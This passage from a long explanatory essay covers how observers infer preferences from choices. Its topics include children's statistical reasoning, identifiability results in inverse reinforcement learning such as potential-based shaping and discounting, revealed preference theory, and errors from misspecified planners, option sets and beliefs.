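| 50% | 1.29 | about 1 in 32 |
| 18% | 1.67 | about 1 in 5,300 |

Squirrel did the same thing each time, so the children must have used the contents of the box. This makes sense because, as the last column shows, a puppet with no preference would almost never take five rare toys in a row, but could take only red discs from a box that held nothing else.

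With three toys to choose from, children who guessed would pick the target an average of 0.67 times out of 2. The children averaged 0.96 with the all-red box, which Lucas and colleagues say is not a statistically significant difference from chance. If the difference is real, Lucas and colleagues suggest that the children may have assumed an option nobody showed them, in which Squirrel left the discs alone and did something else. Redness would then no longer be shared by every option. They predict that the bias towards the disc would disappear if the experimenter made it clear that Squirrel had to take something.

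The team also tested toddlers aged 18 to 24 months, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Preschoolers Use Statistics to Understand Others*. The children watched an adult take five toys of one kind from a box in which that kind made up either 18 or 82 per cent of the toys. The adult played happily with the five toys in both cases, but the toddlers inferred a preference only when that kind was scarce.

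Ma and Xu (2011) found a similar effect in 16-month-olds, who watched an adult choose a boring toy six times. According to Lucas and colleagues, the infants later offered the adult a boring toy 44 per cent of the time if exciting toys had outnumbered the boring ones, and 9 per cent of the time if the boring toy had been the only option. In *Infants Use Statistical Sampling to Understand the Psychological World*, Wellman, Kushnir and colleagues (2016) extended the work to 10-month-olds by measuring how long they looked at events. These studies support one another, but they are not independent replications because Xu worked on all of them.

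It is also unclear how children make these judgements. Placi et al. (2020) tested whether 12-month-olds and three- and four-year-olds use the proportions of objects to judge how likely a random draw is, and found that neither group did. The infants' result is hard to interpret because they also failed a control task in which the outcome was certain. If preschoolers cannot use proportions, they must tell the 18 per cent box from the 50 per cent box some other way. But they can discount the all-red box just by noticing that it holds nothing else, so the result that matters most for shared features does not depend on children understanding probability.

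### Seeing a preference where there was no choice

Adults do not always discount so well. A Macmillan psychology textbook describes an experiment by Jones and Harris in which participants read an essay favourable to Fidel Castro. They judged that the writer had a relatively favourable opinion of Castro, even when they knew the writer had been assigned that side. The writer had no other option, so the essay's position was not evidence of the writer's opinion.

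In *The rocky road from acts to dispositions*, Jones (1979) concluded that this tendency was robust, although critics had suggested that the result came from flaws in the early experiments. Walker, Smith and Vul (2022) review several explanations. Jones proposed that observers start from the behaviour and adjust too little for the situation. Others have proposed that observers are unaware of the situation or have unrealistic expectations of how people behave in it.

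This is compatible with the card experiment, where participants ranked the single-option cards lowest but may still have believed that the person probably liked X. The cards also showed every rejected option beside the chosen one, which may have made it easier to see when there was no alternative.

### Whether the inferences are accurate

A 2025 paper, *A Rational Framework for Group-Based Selective Social Learning*, cites the work of Kushnir, Lucas, Jern and their colleagues as evidence that people are "adept at inferring preferences from behaviour", but these experiments could not test whether people's inferences are accurate. Squirrel was a puppet, and the people on the cards were hypothetical, so there were no real preferences to compare with the participants' answers. The high correlations show that people's judgements resemble those of a particular Bayesian model. *Emotion prediction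 as computation over a generative theory of mind* has the same limitation, because its observers drew consistent conclusions about game-show contestants from single decisions that the researchers had made up.

A judgement can also match the model and still be wrong, if the model itself is wrong. Jern and colleagues give the example of a commuter who drives instead of taking a red bus. If a blue bus, identical except for its colour, is also available, their model infers a stronger preference for driving because the commuter has turned down two options instead of one. But the two buses are effectively the same option, so adding the second should not change the inference.

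Even with a good model of choice, what an observer infers depends on their prior, and people may base their priors on their own tastes. Jern and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Orhun and Urminsky, who found that people's attitudes to political candidates influenced their judgements of what other voters thought of those candidates, even when those voters had voted differently. An observer who likes cookies may assume that Alice does too, and if every box had a cookie, the observer could not use her order to check that assumption.

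## Preferences hidden in sequences of decisions

In the experiments with candy and toys, each choice was separate, and an observer could list everything an option contained. In a sequence of decisions, the agent chooses among whole policies, and it is harder to see what they all have in common.

As with the driver's routes, the value of a policy is the weighted sum of its expected feature counts, so the argument about flats also applies here. If a feature's expected discounted count is the same under every policy, the feature adds the same amount to every policy's value, and its weight cannot be inferred from behaviour.

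### Two routes to the same place

A walker sets out from a farm and goes home either through the woods or past the market. The walk ends at home. The environment has four states, and the walker receives the reward of each state when she is in it. With a discount factor of 0.9, the routes are worth

woods: r(farm) + 0.9 r(woods) + 0.81 r(home)

market: r(farm) + 0.9 r(market) + 0.81 r(home)

The difference is 0.9 × [r(woods) − r(market)]. If the woods are worth 2 and the market 1, the difference is 0.9, and under softmax she takes the woods 71 per cent of the time. Home may be worth 100 or −100 to her, but she gets there after two steps either way, so its reward cancels. An observer might conclude that she wants to be at home because every walk ends there, which is the same mistake the learner made by counting noisy roads.

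With the states in the order farm, woods, market and home, the matrix M has the single row (0, 0.9, −0.9, 0). The choice therefore stays the same if the reward of the farm changes, if the reward of home changes, or if the rewards of the woods and the market change by the same amount.

A destination that every route reaches can still affect behaviour if some routes get there sooner. Suppose the market path also crosses a bridge, which is worth nothing but makes that route one step longer. Home now contributes 0.81 r(home) through the woods and 0.729 r(home) past the market. If home is worth 100, this adds 8.1 to the woods route's lead, and the walker almost never goes past the market. Without discounting (a discount factor of 1), home would add the same value to both routes.

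### A fixed reward for every step

Suppose the walker also gets an amount c for every step she takes, positive if she enjoys walking and negative if it tires her. Over T steps this adds

c(1 + γ + … + γᵀ⁻¹) = c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ)

On the original map both routes have two steps, so each gains 1.9c and the choice stays the same. With the bridge, the woods route still gains 1.9c, but the market route gains 2.71c because its extra step adds 0.81c. An observer who knew the other rewards could work out c from how often she takes the longer route.

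Whether c cancels also depends on whether the walker keeps collecting it after she arrives home. If she stays there forever and collects c at every step, c adds c/(1 − γ) = 10c to the return of every policy, so it cancels whatever the lengths of the routes. If she stops collecting c when she arrives, it does not cancel, because it is then a reward for being on the road rather than at home, and the two routes keep her on the road for different lengths of time. The common statement that adding a constant to the reward changes nothing is therefore true of tasks that never end or always last equally long, but not of tasks that the agent can finish early.

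### Rewards that cancel over time

A feature can differ at every step and still have the same total on every route. Ng, Harada and Russell described a large family of such features in 1999. Choose any function Φ that gives each state a number, called its potential, and add the following to the reward for moving from state s to state s′:

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted additions are

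[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) in the second, γ²Φ(s₂) cancels in the same way, and so on. If the process never ends, or ends in a state with potential zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent cannot change where it started, so this addition, called potential-based shaping, contributes the same total under every policy.

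If the woods have a potential of 10 and the other three states have a potential of 0, entering the woods adds 0.9 × 10 = 9 to the reward, and leaving them subtracts 10. The subtraction comes one step later, so it is discounted to 9, and the total for the woods route doesn't change. The market route's reward doesn't change at either step. A walker who loves entering the woods and hates leaving them therefore chooses exactly as she would without these feelings. An observer looking only at single steps would see 9, −10 and 0, and could easily think that this feature varied between the options.

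Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a way to detect such features. An action's advantage for a feature is how much more of the feature the agent can expect after that action than on average from the same state. They prove that the shaping terms are exactly the rewards for which every action has zero advantage under every policy. For softmax agents, they also show that the Fisher information about a weight is proportional to the average squared advantage, summed over the steps, which is the sequential form of the earlier calculation for light and running water. The directions in weight space that choices give no information about are the same whatever the true weights are, so an observer can work them out from the environment and the features alone.

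### Any value function will do

For a softmax agent in a single environment, shaping accounts for all the ambiguity. The main theorem of *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* concerns a policy π that gives every action a positive probability. Assign any number v(s) to each state. Then exactly one reward function makes π the softmax policy and v its value function:

r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (expected v of the next state)

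Here λ sets how random the agent's choices are, and the earlier examples all used λ = 1.

The formula comes from rearranging the softmax rule. The log probability of an action is [Q(s, a) − V(s)]/λ, where Q(s, a) is the reward now plus the discounted value of what follows, and V(s) is the value of the state. Solving for the reward gives the formula, with V in place of v. The harder part is to show that an agent with this reward has the value function v. In each state, the gap between the agent's actual value and v is a kind of average of the gaps in the next states, multiplied by γ. The largest gap can therefore be no larger than γ times itself, so it cannot be positive. By the same reasoning, the smallest gap cannot be negative, so the gap is zero everywhere.

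In the town with ten junctions, the driver's policy is not enough to determine the rewards. Determining them takes ten more numbers, which are the values of the junctions.

Three walkers, Ada, Ben and Cleo, all take the woods 71 per cent of the time. The logs of the two probabilities are −0.34 and −1.24. We set v to zero everywhere for Ada, to 10 in the woods for Ben, and to 10 at the market for Cleo. The theorem then gives the rewards below, which are assigned to steps instead of states. The last column shows what each walker would do with the same rewards and a discount factor of 0.5.

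| Walker | Farm to woods | Farm to market | Woods to home | Market to home | Takes woods, γ = 0.9 | Takes woods, γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | −0.34 | −1.24 | 0 | 0 | 71% | 71% |
| Ben | −9.34 | −1.24 | 10 | 0 | 71% | 4% |
| Cleo | −0.34 | −10.24 | 0 | 10 | 71% | 99% |

Ada cares only about which way she sets off. Ben dislikes walking to the woods but enjoys the path from there to his home, and Cleo feels the same about the market. Each walker's choice at the farm depends on the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows, and the observer sees the effect of this sum but not its two parts. Once the walkers become less patient, later rewards count for less and the three behave very differently.

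Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, state the theorem in its present form. Two rewards lead to the same softmax policy if and only if they differ by

c(s) − γ × (expected c of the next state)

for some function c. This is potential-based shaping with Φ = −c, averaged over the possible next states. One compatible reward is always the logarithm of the policy itself, which is how Ada got her rewards.

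The same paper shows that an observer can still learn the difference in value between any two policies. Shaping adds the same amount to the value of every policy, so this difference is the same for every compatible reward. For Ada, Ben and Cleo alike, always taking the woods is worth 0.90 more than always taking the market. An observer can also predict what the agent will do when some options disappear, as when a streaming platform drops a title or a hospital restricts its treatments. These conclusions hold for the discount factor and transition probabilities under which the agent acted. Van der Laan and colleagues warn that comparisons under other ones generally need further assumptions, and the last column of the table is an example.

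### Picking one reward

Analysts who need a single reward function usually add a normalisation, a condition that only one of the compatible rewards satisfies. The most common one picks an anchor action in each state and sets that action's reward to zero. Another makes the rewards of the actions in each state sum to zero. Van der Laan and colleagues treat both as cases of a more general condition, which fixes the average reward in each state under a reference policy. They prove that exactly one compatible reward satisfies this condition.

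For the three walkers, suppose the anchors are the path to the market and the two paths home. Setting their rewards to zero gives the path to the woods a reward of 0.90. Making the rewards in each state sum to zero instead gives 0.45 for the path to the woods, −0.45 for the path to the market and zero for each path home, since it is the only action in its state. Both sets of rewards reproduce the 71 per cent.

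Both normalisations assume the paths home are worth nothing, and the walks provide no evidence for this. If the real walker is Ben, an analyst using either normalisation would predict that an impatient Ben takes the woods 71 per cent of the time, when the correct figure is 4 per cent. A normalisation recovers the true reward only if the true reward satisfies it. There may be good reasons from outside the data to think it does, for example if one of the actions is to do nothing and get nothing. Data from another source that shows the rewards of some actions could also supply the missing numbers.

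Some methods normalise implicitly. According to *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, many IRL methods in effect treat the probability of an action as proportional to the exponential of its immediate reward. This amounts to assuming that the value function is constant, so the agent, like Ada, has no reason to look ahead.

Researchers also often assume that the reward depends on the state but not on the action. The data can refute this assumption, because some policies fit no reward of this kind. If one does fit, the observer may be able to identify it up to a constant. When transitions involve no chance, this is possible exactly when all the states are linked. Two states are linked if the agent can move directly to either of them from the same state, or if a chain of such links connects them. The woods and the market are linked through the farm, but home is linked to neither,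 because no state offers a choice between home and another state. Home's reward therefore stays unknown even under this assumption.

### Places the agent never goes

The theorem for softmax agents assumes that the observer knows the policy in every state, but an observer can learn the policy from behaviour only in states the agent visits. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour cover this case for tasks with a fixed number of steps, including those with continuous states and actions. They prove that two rewards lead to the same distribution of observed behaviour if and only if they differ by shaping plus arbitrary changes to the rewards of states and actions that the agent reaches with probability zero.

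A softmax agent gives every action a positive probability, so the only states it never reaches are those that no agent could reach from the same start. If the walker's region includes an island with no ferry, a reward of 1,000 on the island has no effect on her walks. Her walks therefore can't reveal whether she values the island, just as a choice among flats without saunas can't reveal whether someone wants a sauna. An observer who maps the region from her movements won't know the island exists.

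The observer can in principle learn the rewards of places she could reach but seldom visits, because staying away from them is a choice, though rare visits make learning slow. If an agent always takes the best action, staying away shows only that a place is not worth the trip, not how bad it is.

### Environments that allow identification

An observer can sometimes recover the whole reward function from one environment, up to a constant, if the task has a known end. In *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021) study softmax agents that act for a fixed number of steps in deterministic environments. They assume that an action in a given state earns the same reward whenever the agent takes it. As the end approaches, the agent has fewer steps left to plan for, so its policy changes even though its rewards do not. These changes give the observer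 evidence about the rewards that is missing in a task that never ends, because there the policy stays the same.

Their argument starts with trajectories, which are whole sequences of states and actions. If each action has a certain outcome, the probability of a trajectory is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. The observer can therefore work out the difference in total reward between any two trajectories from the same start, but must still divide the totals among the individual steps. Without discounting, each total is the sum of the step rewards, each multiplied by the number of times the trajectory uses that step. This gives a system of linear equations much like Mw = b, with trajectories in place of flats. The rewards are identifiable if the matrix of counts has full column rank.

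Whether choices can reveal a change in rewards depends on the cycles in the environment. Suppose the pilot of a mail boat must cross a lake every day, and she can choose which village to visit but not which shore. Now suppose the reward of every village on the north shore rises by 10 and the reward of every village on the south shore falls by 10. Over a fixed number of days, every schedule from the same start spends the same number of days on each shore, so the change adds the same total to every schedule and does not affect her choices. Every cycle in this environment has an even length, because the pilot needs an even number of crossings to return to a village.

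If she can also stay in a village for a day, two schedules can differ in how many days they spend in the north, and the observer can learn what those days are worth to her from how often she stays. Kim and colleagues prove a general version for environments in which the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. With a long enough horizon, the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when no whole number greater than 1 divides the length of every cycle. A single state in which the agent can stay is enough, since it creates a cycle of length 1. They advise neuroscientists to let mice stand still in a maze when trying to infer what the mice value from their behaviour.

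This result is useful, but it requires more than most records of behaviour provide. The observer has to see many complete runs, and the agent has to know when they will end. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* shows that if the reward for a step can change over time, any values at the earlier steps fit the behaviour, so all the ambiguity returns. The paper also extends the result to environments with random outcomes, provided that the agent's actions have sufficiently varied effects. Without a deadline, the observer can instead watch the same agent in a second, suitably different environment.

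### Optimal agents and two kinds of softmax agent

How much an observer can learn also depends on how the agent turns rewards into actions. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) compare three models of the agent: optimal, maximal causal entropy and Boltzmann-rational.

Optimal agents leave the most ambiguity about their rewards, because an observer learns only that each chosen action was at least as good as the alternatives. The observer can fit any optimal policy perfectly by assigning the same positive reward to whichever action the agent takes in each state and zero to all other actions.

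The other two agents both use softmax but plan differently. A Boltzmann-rational agent values each action as if it will choose optimally afterwards. A maximal causal entropy agent, the kind in the theorem about value functions, allows for its own later randomness and counts variety as a benefit. A junction with two exits worth 5 each is worth 5 to the Boltzmann-rational agent and 5 + log 2, or about 5.69, to the other. In both cases the behaviour determines the reward up to potential-based shaping. But an observer who assumes the wrong model will misjudge the value of every junction with several good exits, and more data from the same agent will not correct the error.

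Skalse and Abate also let the reward depend on the state that follows an action, which adds another kind of ambiguity. Suppose the walker meets a deer on half her trips to the woods. She may get a reward of 2 when she sees one and 0 when she does not, or a reward of 1 every time. Both rewards average 1 per trip, so she makes the same choices either way. If the deer leave, she loses interest in the woods in the first case but not the second.

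### Agents whose preferences change with time

The exponential discounting used so far describes people poorly. Behavioural research suggests that hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward after t steps counts for 1/(1 + kt), fits them better. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) extends the theory to such agents, whose preferences can reverse as time passes.

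In their example, an agent can join a gym or go home. Joining, exercising and enjoying the benefits are successive steps with rewards of −1, −16 and 30, and going home has a reward of 0. With k = 1, the full plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, which beats going home. Once the agent has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is now better. Agents with the same rewards and discounting can respond to this reversal differently. A resolute agent keeps to its original plan and exercises. A naive agent joins, expecting to exercise, and then goes home. A sophisticated agent foresees that it would go home after joining, so it never joins.

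Skalse and Abate prove that the behaviour of softmax versions of the naive and sophisticated agents determines the reward up to a modified form of potential shaping. This modified form has no simple formula like γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), and the analyst has to compute it backwards from the end of the task. They leave the exact ambiguity for resolute agents open, because how these agents behave in a state can depend on when they reach it.

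They also find that an observer can almost never use the inferred reward to work out what the agent would do if it discounted exponentially. If the two kinds of discounting differ at the first step of delay, the inference fails in any task that ends within a fixed number of steps and in which actions have some influence on the next state. For every reward in such a task, there is another that produces the same observed behaviour but a different optimal policy under exponential discounting. If the two kinds of discounting differ only at later steps, this still happens in some environments. The problem does not require hyperbolic discounting, since Ada, Ben and Cleo all discounted exponentially.

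Skalse and Abate conclude that IRL alone may be unable to adequately characterise such agents' preferences. How much this matters depends on what counts as the agent's preferences. The ambiguity does not affect a prediction of whether a gym member will exercise next week in the same circumstances. But an adviser who wants to know what the member would choose if her preferences did not shift with time needs the reward itself, and cannot infer it from her attendance record.

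## Which gaps are harmless, which can be closed and which cannot

Some ambiguities about an agent's rewards do not affect any decision. Others matter, but watching the agent choose in different circumstances would remove them. Amin and Singh separate the two kinds by asking how the agent would behave in every possible environment, not just the observed one.

Two reward functions are behaviourally equivalent if the same policies are optimal under both in every environment with the same states, whatever the actions, transition probabilities and discount factor. Ambiguity between equivalent functions is called representational. These functions describe the same wants in different units or from a different zero point, so no observation can tell them apart. Ambiguity between functions that would lead to different behaviour in some environment is called experimental, because observing the agent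 in that environment would remove it.

Amin and Singh prove that two reward functions are equivalent exactly when rescaling each to run from 0 to 1 gives the same result. Rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) for four states are equivalent to (0, ⅓, ⅔, 1), because subtracting 1 and dividing by 3 turns the first list into the second. The proof assumes an agent that always acts optimally in a task that never ends. Adding a constant to every reward can change behavior in a task that the agent can finish early, and multiplying every reward by a positive constant can change the behavior of a softmax agent with a fixed amount of noise.

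No experiment on an optimal agent can rule out the all-zero reward. Amin and Singh class this ambiguity as representational, although the all-zero reward is not equivalent to the reward of an agent that wants something. They require an IRL method to succeed only when the true reward varies between states.

They illustrate experimental ambiguity with a grid of squares and walls, in which an agent always takes a shortest path to square x. The agent may care only about x, or it may also get a smaller reward from square y and pass through y when that does not lengthen the trip. Moving the walls shows which explanation is right. In one new layout, the agent's route shows that it also values y. In another, the agent goes to y instead of x when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, which gives a rough idea of how the two rewards compare. The ambiguity between Ada, Ben and Cleo is also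 experimental, since a lower discount factor was enough to make them behave differently.

The weight on running water is experimentally ambiguous as long as a flat without running water is possible. Suppose flat E has light 3, a rent of €600 and no running water, so its features are (3, 6, 0). Choosing between E and flat B, the tenant would take B 95 per cent of the time if her weight on water were 5, and 12 per cent of the time if it were 0. The observer would learn more about this weight from a few such choices than from a million choices between A and B.

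Some features, such as gravity, are part of every flat that anyone could build on Earth. If gravity's only effect is to add the same amount to the utility of each flat, its weight just moves the zero point, and the ambiguity about that weight is representational for any decision about flats.

Other features could vary, but the chooser will never get to choose them. If a town forbids landlords to let flats without running water, the tenant will never face a choice between B and E. The town council may still have to decide whether to keep paying for the water supply, and the right decision depends on the weight the tenant gives to running water, which cannot be inferred from her choices of flat.

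### When not knowing has a cost

Suppose the observer has learned the tenant's weights on light and rent, sets the unknown weight on water to 0, and picks a flat for her from B and E.

| True weight on water | Utility of E | Utility of B | Observer picks | Utility lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 1.2 | −5.8 | E | 0 |
| 0 | 1.2 | −0.8 | E | 0 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | E | 0 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 4.2 | E | 3 |

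A tenant whose true weight is 5 loses 3 units of utility, equivalent to €1,000 a month given her weight on rent. The mistake does no harm if the true weight is 2 or less. If the observer set the weight to 5 instead, it would pick B, and a tenant whose true weight is 0 would lose 2 units.

The same ignorance is harmless if the observer has to pick between flats A and D. Nobody has seen the tenant choose between these two, but their feature difference, (1, 3, 0), is the A − B row minus the C − D row. A's utility is therefore 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1 higher than D's, whatever water is worth to her.

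A silent direction v is harmless for a decision if v·(φᵢ − φⱼ) = 0 for every pair of options the observer might pick. The direction (0, 0, 1) gives 0 for the pair A and D, and −1 for the pair E and B. The observer can check this before acting, without knowing the true weights. If any result is not zero, a mistake is possible but not certain, as the first three rows of the table show.

### Is a preference that no choice reveals a preference at all?

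The calculation of the tenant's loss takes for granted that she has a weight on running water. Someone who thinks that preferences are nothing more than patterns of choice could object as follows:

1. To prefer one option to another is to choose it when both are available.
2. The tenant has never chosen between a flat with running water and an otherwise identical flat without it.
3. Therefore she has no preference about running water, and the observer has not missed anything.

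This view of preference comes from revealed preference theory. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed to define preferences in terms of choice, which would eliminate "reference to mental states altogether", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it. He did not need mental states because the standard theory of consumer demand requires only a simple restriction on choices. As Guala summarises it in *Preferences: Neither Behavioural nor Mental* (2019), someone who picks one batch of goods over another does not at the same time pick the second over the first. The tenant's choices between A and B can satisfy this restriction without anyone assigning a value to water.

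In *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, Beck (2024) distinguishes three versions of revealed preference theory. The first is a research programme for deriving utility functions from choices. The second is the claim that economists should use only choices as evidence. The third and strongest is the claim that preferences are patterns of choice, and the objection depends on it. An economist who accepts only the second claim should conclude that the tenant's preference about water is unknown, not that she has none.

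There are reasons to accept the strong claim that preferences are choices. Economists mostly have data on choices, and under this definition they do not also have to infer what is in people's heads. The definition also works for committees, animals and robots, whose inner workings may have little in common with human psychology. And a weight on water that has never affected a choice looks like an unnecessary addition to the theory.

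But a definition based only on actual choices gives strange results. Hausman (2023), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, points out that if he has never chosen between bran flakes and toast with marmalade, nothing follows about which he prefers. Suppose instead that preferring a to b means never choosing b when a is available. By this definition, the tenant prefers having water, because she has never chosen a flat without water when one with it was available. She also prefers not having water, because she has never chosen a flat with water when one without it was available.

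Defenders of revealed preference can avoid this objection by counting hypothetical choices. Thoma's *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020), which Hausman quotes, defines an agent who prefers a to b as one who "does or would choose a over b from some specified choice set". Under this definition the objection fails, because a tenant with a weight of 5 and a tenant with a weight of 0 already differ in how they would choose between B and E, even though nobody has offered them that choice.

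Hausman thinks that a disposition to choose something if one believed it to be available is already a mental state. He takes preferences to be rankings in the agent's mind that account for everything the agent finds relevant, so people can have preferences about things they do not choose. A voter's preference for one candidate to win explains her vote, although she does not choose the winner. In a game where one player moves first and the other then picks the outcome, the first player needs preferences among outcomes that only the second can pick. The tenant's interest in the council's decision about the water supply is also a preference about something the tenant does not choose.

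Guala disagrees that preferences must be mental. He treats them as dispositions that depend on beliefs and whose causes can differ between a person and a committee. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, compare preferences to electrons, which physicists take to be real despite being unable to observe them directly. On any of these accounts, the tenant can have a preference about water that the tenant's choices do not reveal.

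Beck uses an example of Thoma's to show why the difference matters for prediction. An agent drinks coffee on ordinary days, but tea before an important meeting because it keeps her calm. An observer who sees her only on ordinary days could assign coffee a higher utility than tea on every occasion. This adequately summarizes the observed choices but wrongly describes what produces them, so it will incorrectly predict that she drinks coffee before an important meeting.

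The objection is more convincing when the agent has no settled disposition. Hausman accepts that real people's preferences are incomplete and that a complete ranking is an idealisation. Most tenants know how they would feel about a flat without running water, but someone asked to compare two ways of life that nobody has tried may have no answer. In that case, there may be no weight for an observer to find.

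### When the chooser's rationality is unknown

So far we have assumed that the observer knows how the tenant's weights lead to her choices. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. The observer knows the policy π and looks for a pair (p, R) such that p(R) = π.

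Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner produces π from that reward function. The proof uses a planner that produces π whatever the reward is. If the tenant always takes flat A over flat B, she may like light, dislike rent and choose well. She may also dislike light, like paying rent and always choose the flat she likes less, or she may take A regardless of what she wants.

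Offering different options does not help when the planner is also unknown. If we reverse the sign of every reward and make the planner pursue the opposite of whatever reward it receives, the policy stays the same in every environment. If the tenant takes B over E, she may want running water and choose well, or she may want to avoid it and choose as badly as possible. An observer who knew that she chose by softmax could infer the weight she gives running water once one of the flats lacked it, but an observer who allows every planner cannot infer it from any set of flats.

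Preferring the simplest explanation is not enough to rule out absurd pairs of planner and reward. Mindermann and Armstrong measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Applying the planner to the reward is a short step that turns any pair that fits the behaviour into the policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. Some absurd pairs come close to this minimum because they need only a few lines of code beyond those for the policy. One combines a reward of zero everywhere with a planner that always outputs the observed policy. Another gives a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, and its planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward.

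Reversing a pair takes just as little code. A sensible account of what someone wants and its exact opposite are therefore about equally simple, provided the programming language can express a reversal briefly. Mindermann and Armstrong also conjecture, with mostly qualitative arguments, that sensible accounts are more complex than the absurd ones, because they must specify each bias in detail, such as how much an irrelevant number changes what a person will pay for wine or for chocolate. The result about opposites does not depend on this conjecture.

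This ambiguity can lead to very large losses. If an assistant knows nothing about someone's reward function, then whatever policy it follows, its loss under some reward function will be at least half the loss from the worst possible mistake. The loss of 3 units over flat E was limited because the observer knew how the tenant felt about light and rent.

The theorem allows planners that nobody would take seriously, which makes it less discouraging than it sounds. The assumption that people choose better options more often than worse ones excludes the reversed tenant. Mindermann and Armstrong call such assumptions normative assumptions, since behaviour alone cannot justify them. They note that people often agree about when someone else is being irrational, so people must already share some of these assumptions.

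But an observer can also assume too much about how a person plans. Steinhardt and Evans, in *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), simulate Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last. One model assumes that she plans optimally apart from softmax noise. After she has put the task off for six days, this model assigns a very high probability to her not caring about finishing. A second model, which also allows for hyperbolic discounting, never does. How strongly her delay suggests indifference therefore depends on what the observer assumes about her planning.

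### When the observer has the wrong option set

An observer who knows how a person chooses may still be wrong about which options the person was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping makes it the only one he notices. A robot that assumes he also considered the cheaper, larger packet will infer that he likes flashy wrapping, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

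This kind of mistake can create false evidence about a shared feature. Suppose the tenant chooses between A and B, and the observer thinks E was also available, although the landlord had already let it. If her weight on water were 0, a softmax tenant with all three options would take E 70 per cent of the time. She never takes it because she can't, but the observer concludes that she values running water highly. A higher weight always fits her choices better, and the false evidence grows stronger with each choice she makes.

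The opposite mistake hides real evidence. If E was available but is missing from the observer's list, the tenant's refusals of E look like ordinary choices between flats with water. The observer would discover the error if the tenant took E, but a tenant with a weight of 5 would do so only about 1.5 per cent of the time.

Freedman and colleagues measured the effect of such mistakes in simulations. A simulated person demonstrated a route across a grid containing lava, and a robot inferred from it how the person valued avoiding lava and how they valued each step. The researchers compared a robot that knew which routes the person could have shown with one that assumed a different set. The table gives the average reward lost because of the wrong assumption, over 24 trials of each kind. "Best route" means the best one in either set.

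| Mistake in the robot's option set | Could the person have shown the best route? | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out real options | Yes | 0.04 |
| Adds unavailable options | Yes | −0.04 |
| Does both | Yes | −0.001 |
| Adds unavailable options | No | 0.228 |
| Does both | No | 2.059 |

The median loss was zero in every row, so the mistake usually did not change what the robot did. A few very large losses, the largest 24.7, account for the average in the last row. In these cases the person had only bad routes to choose from and picked the least bad, but the robot's set contained no worse route to compare it with. In one example, the demonstrated route was longer and crossed more lava than any other in the robot's set, so the robot inferred that the person liked long routes and lava.

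The first two rows are exact opposites because swapping the real and assumed sets turns one mistake into the other. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected loss is zero if the person would show the same route from either set and each pair of sets is as likely as the same pair swapped. Real mistakes need not balance in this way. The loss was 0.666 in a separate test where the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, but the robot assumed that they had rejected a route that avoided the lava but ended elsewhere.

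The researchers suggest that assuming too many options may be safer than assuming too few. For running water, whether it is safer depends on the tenant's actual preference. If her weight is 5, wrongly assuming that E was available moves the estimate in the right direction, since she would have rejected E anyway. If her weight is −5, E would have been her favourite, so the same assumption leads the observer to conclude that she loves running water when she would pay to avoid it.

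### False beliefs

People choose based on what they believe about their options. Guala gives the example of Tony and Vincent, who both eat at Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent prefers it to Pizza Vesuvio. Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio but wrongly thinks it is closed. An observer who ignores their beliefs will conclude that both men prefer Pizza Bella Napoli.

Thoma defends revealed preference theory against such cases by describing options as the agent sees them. On that description, Tony chose from a set that did not include Pizza Vesuvio, so his choice reveals nothing about how he ranks the two restaurants. Beck replies that people believe many things about each option, and that an observer must already know what they care about to pick out the relevant beliefs. Both accept that the observer needs to know something about Tony's beliefs, but a record of where he ate does not contain that information.

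People can also be wrong about what an option will lead to. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who walks to a café that has already closed. An IRL program that assumes the person knew this might infer that they wanted a walk. Someone who takes a drug that is widely known not to work may think it works, have picked up the wrong packet, or want its side effects. *Data for IRL*, a forum post, describes a traveller who takes a long route because she does not know about a shortcut. A program could explain her choice by placing a reward somewhere along the way.

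A feature that varies between options can act like a shared one if the people choosing do not know that it varies. Suppose half the flats in a town have lead pipes, but none of the tenants know this. The observer has a survey of the pipes, so the column for lead in M is not zero and the weight appears to be identifiable. Lead has no effect on the tenants' choices, so if the pipes are unrelated to anything else they care about, the estimated weight approaches zero and its standard error shrinks as the observer collects more data. The observer therefore becomes more certain that tenants do not mind lead. The column of zeros for running water at least shows that the choices contain no evidence about it, but to detect the problem with lead, the observer has to fill in M with the features as the tenants perceive them.

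### Limited attention and defaults

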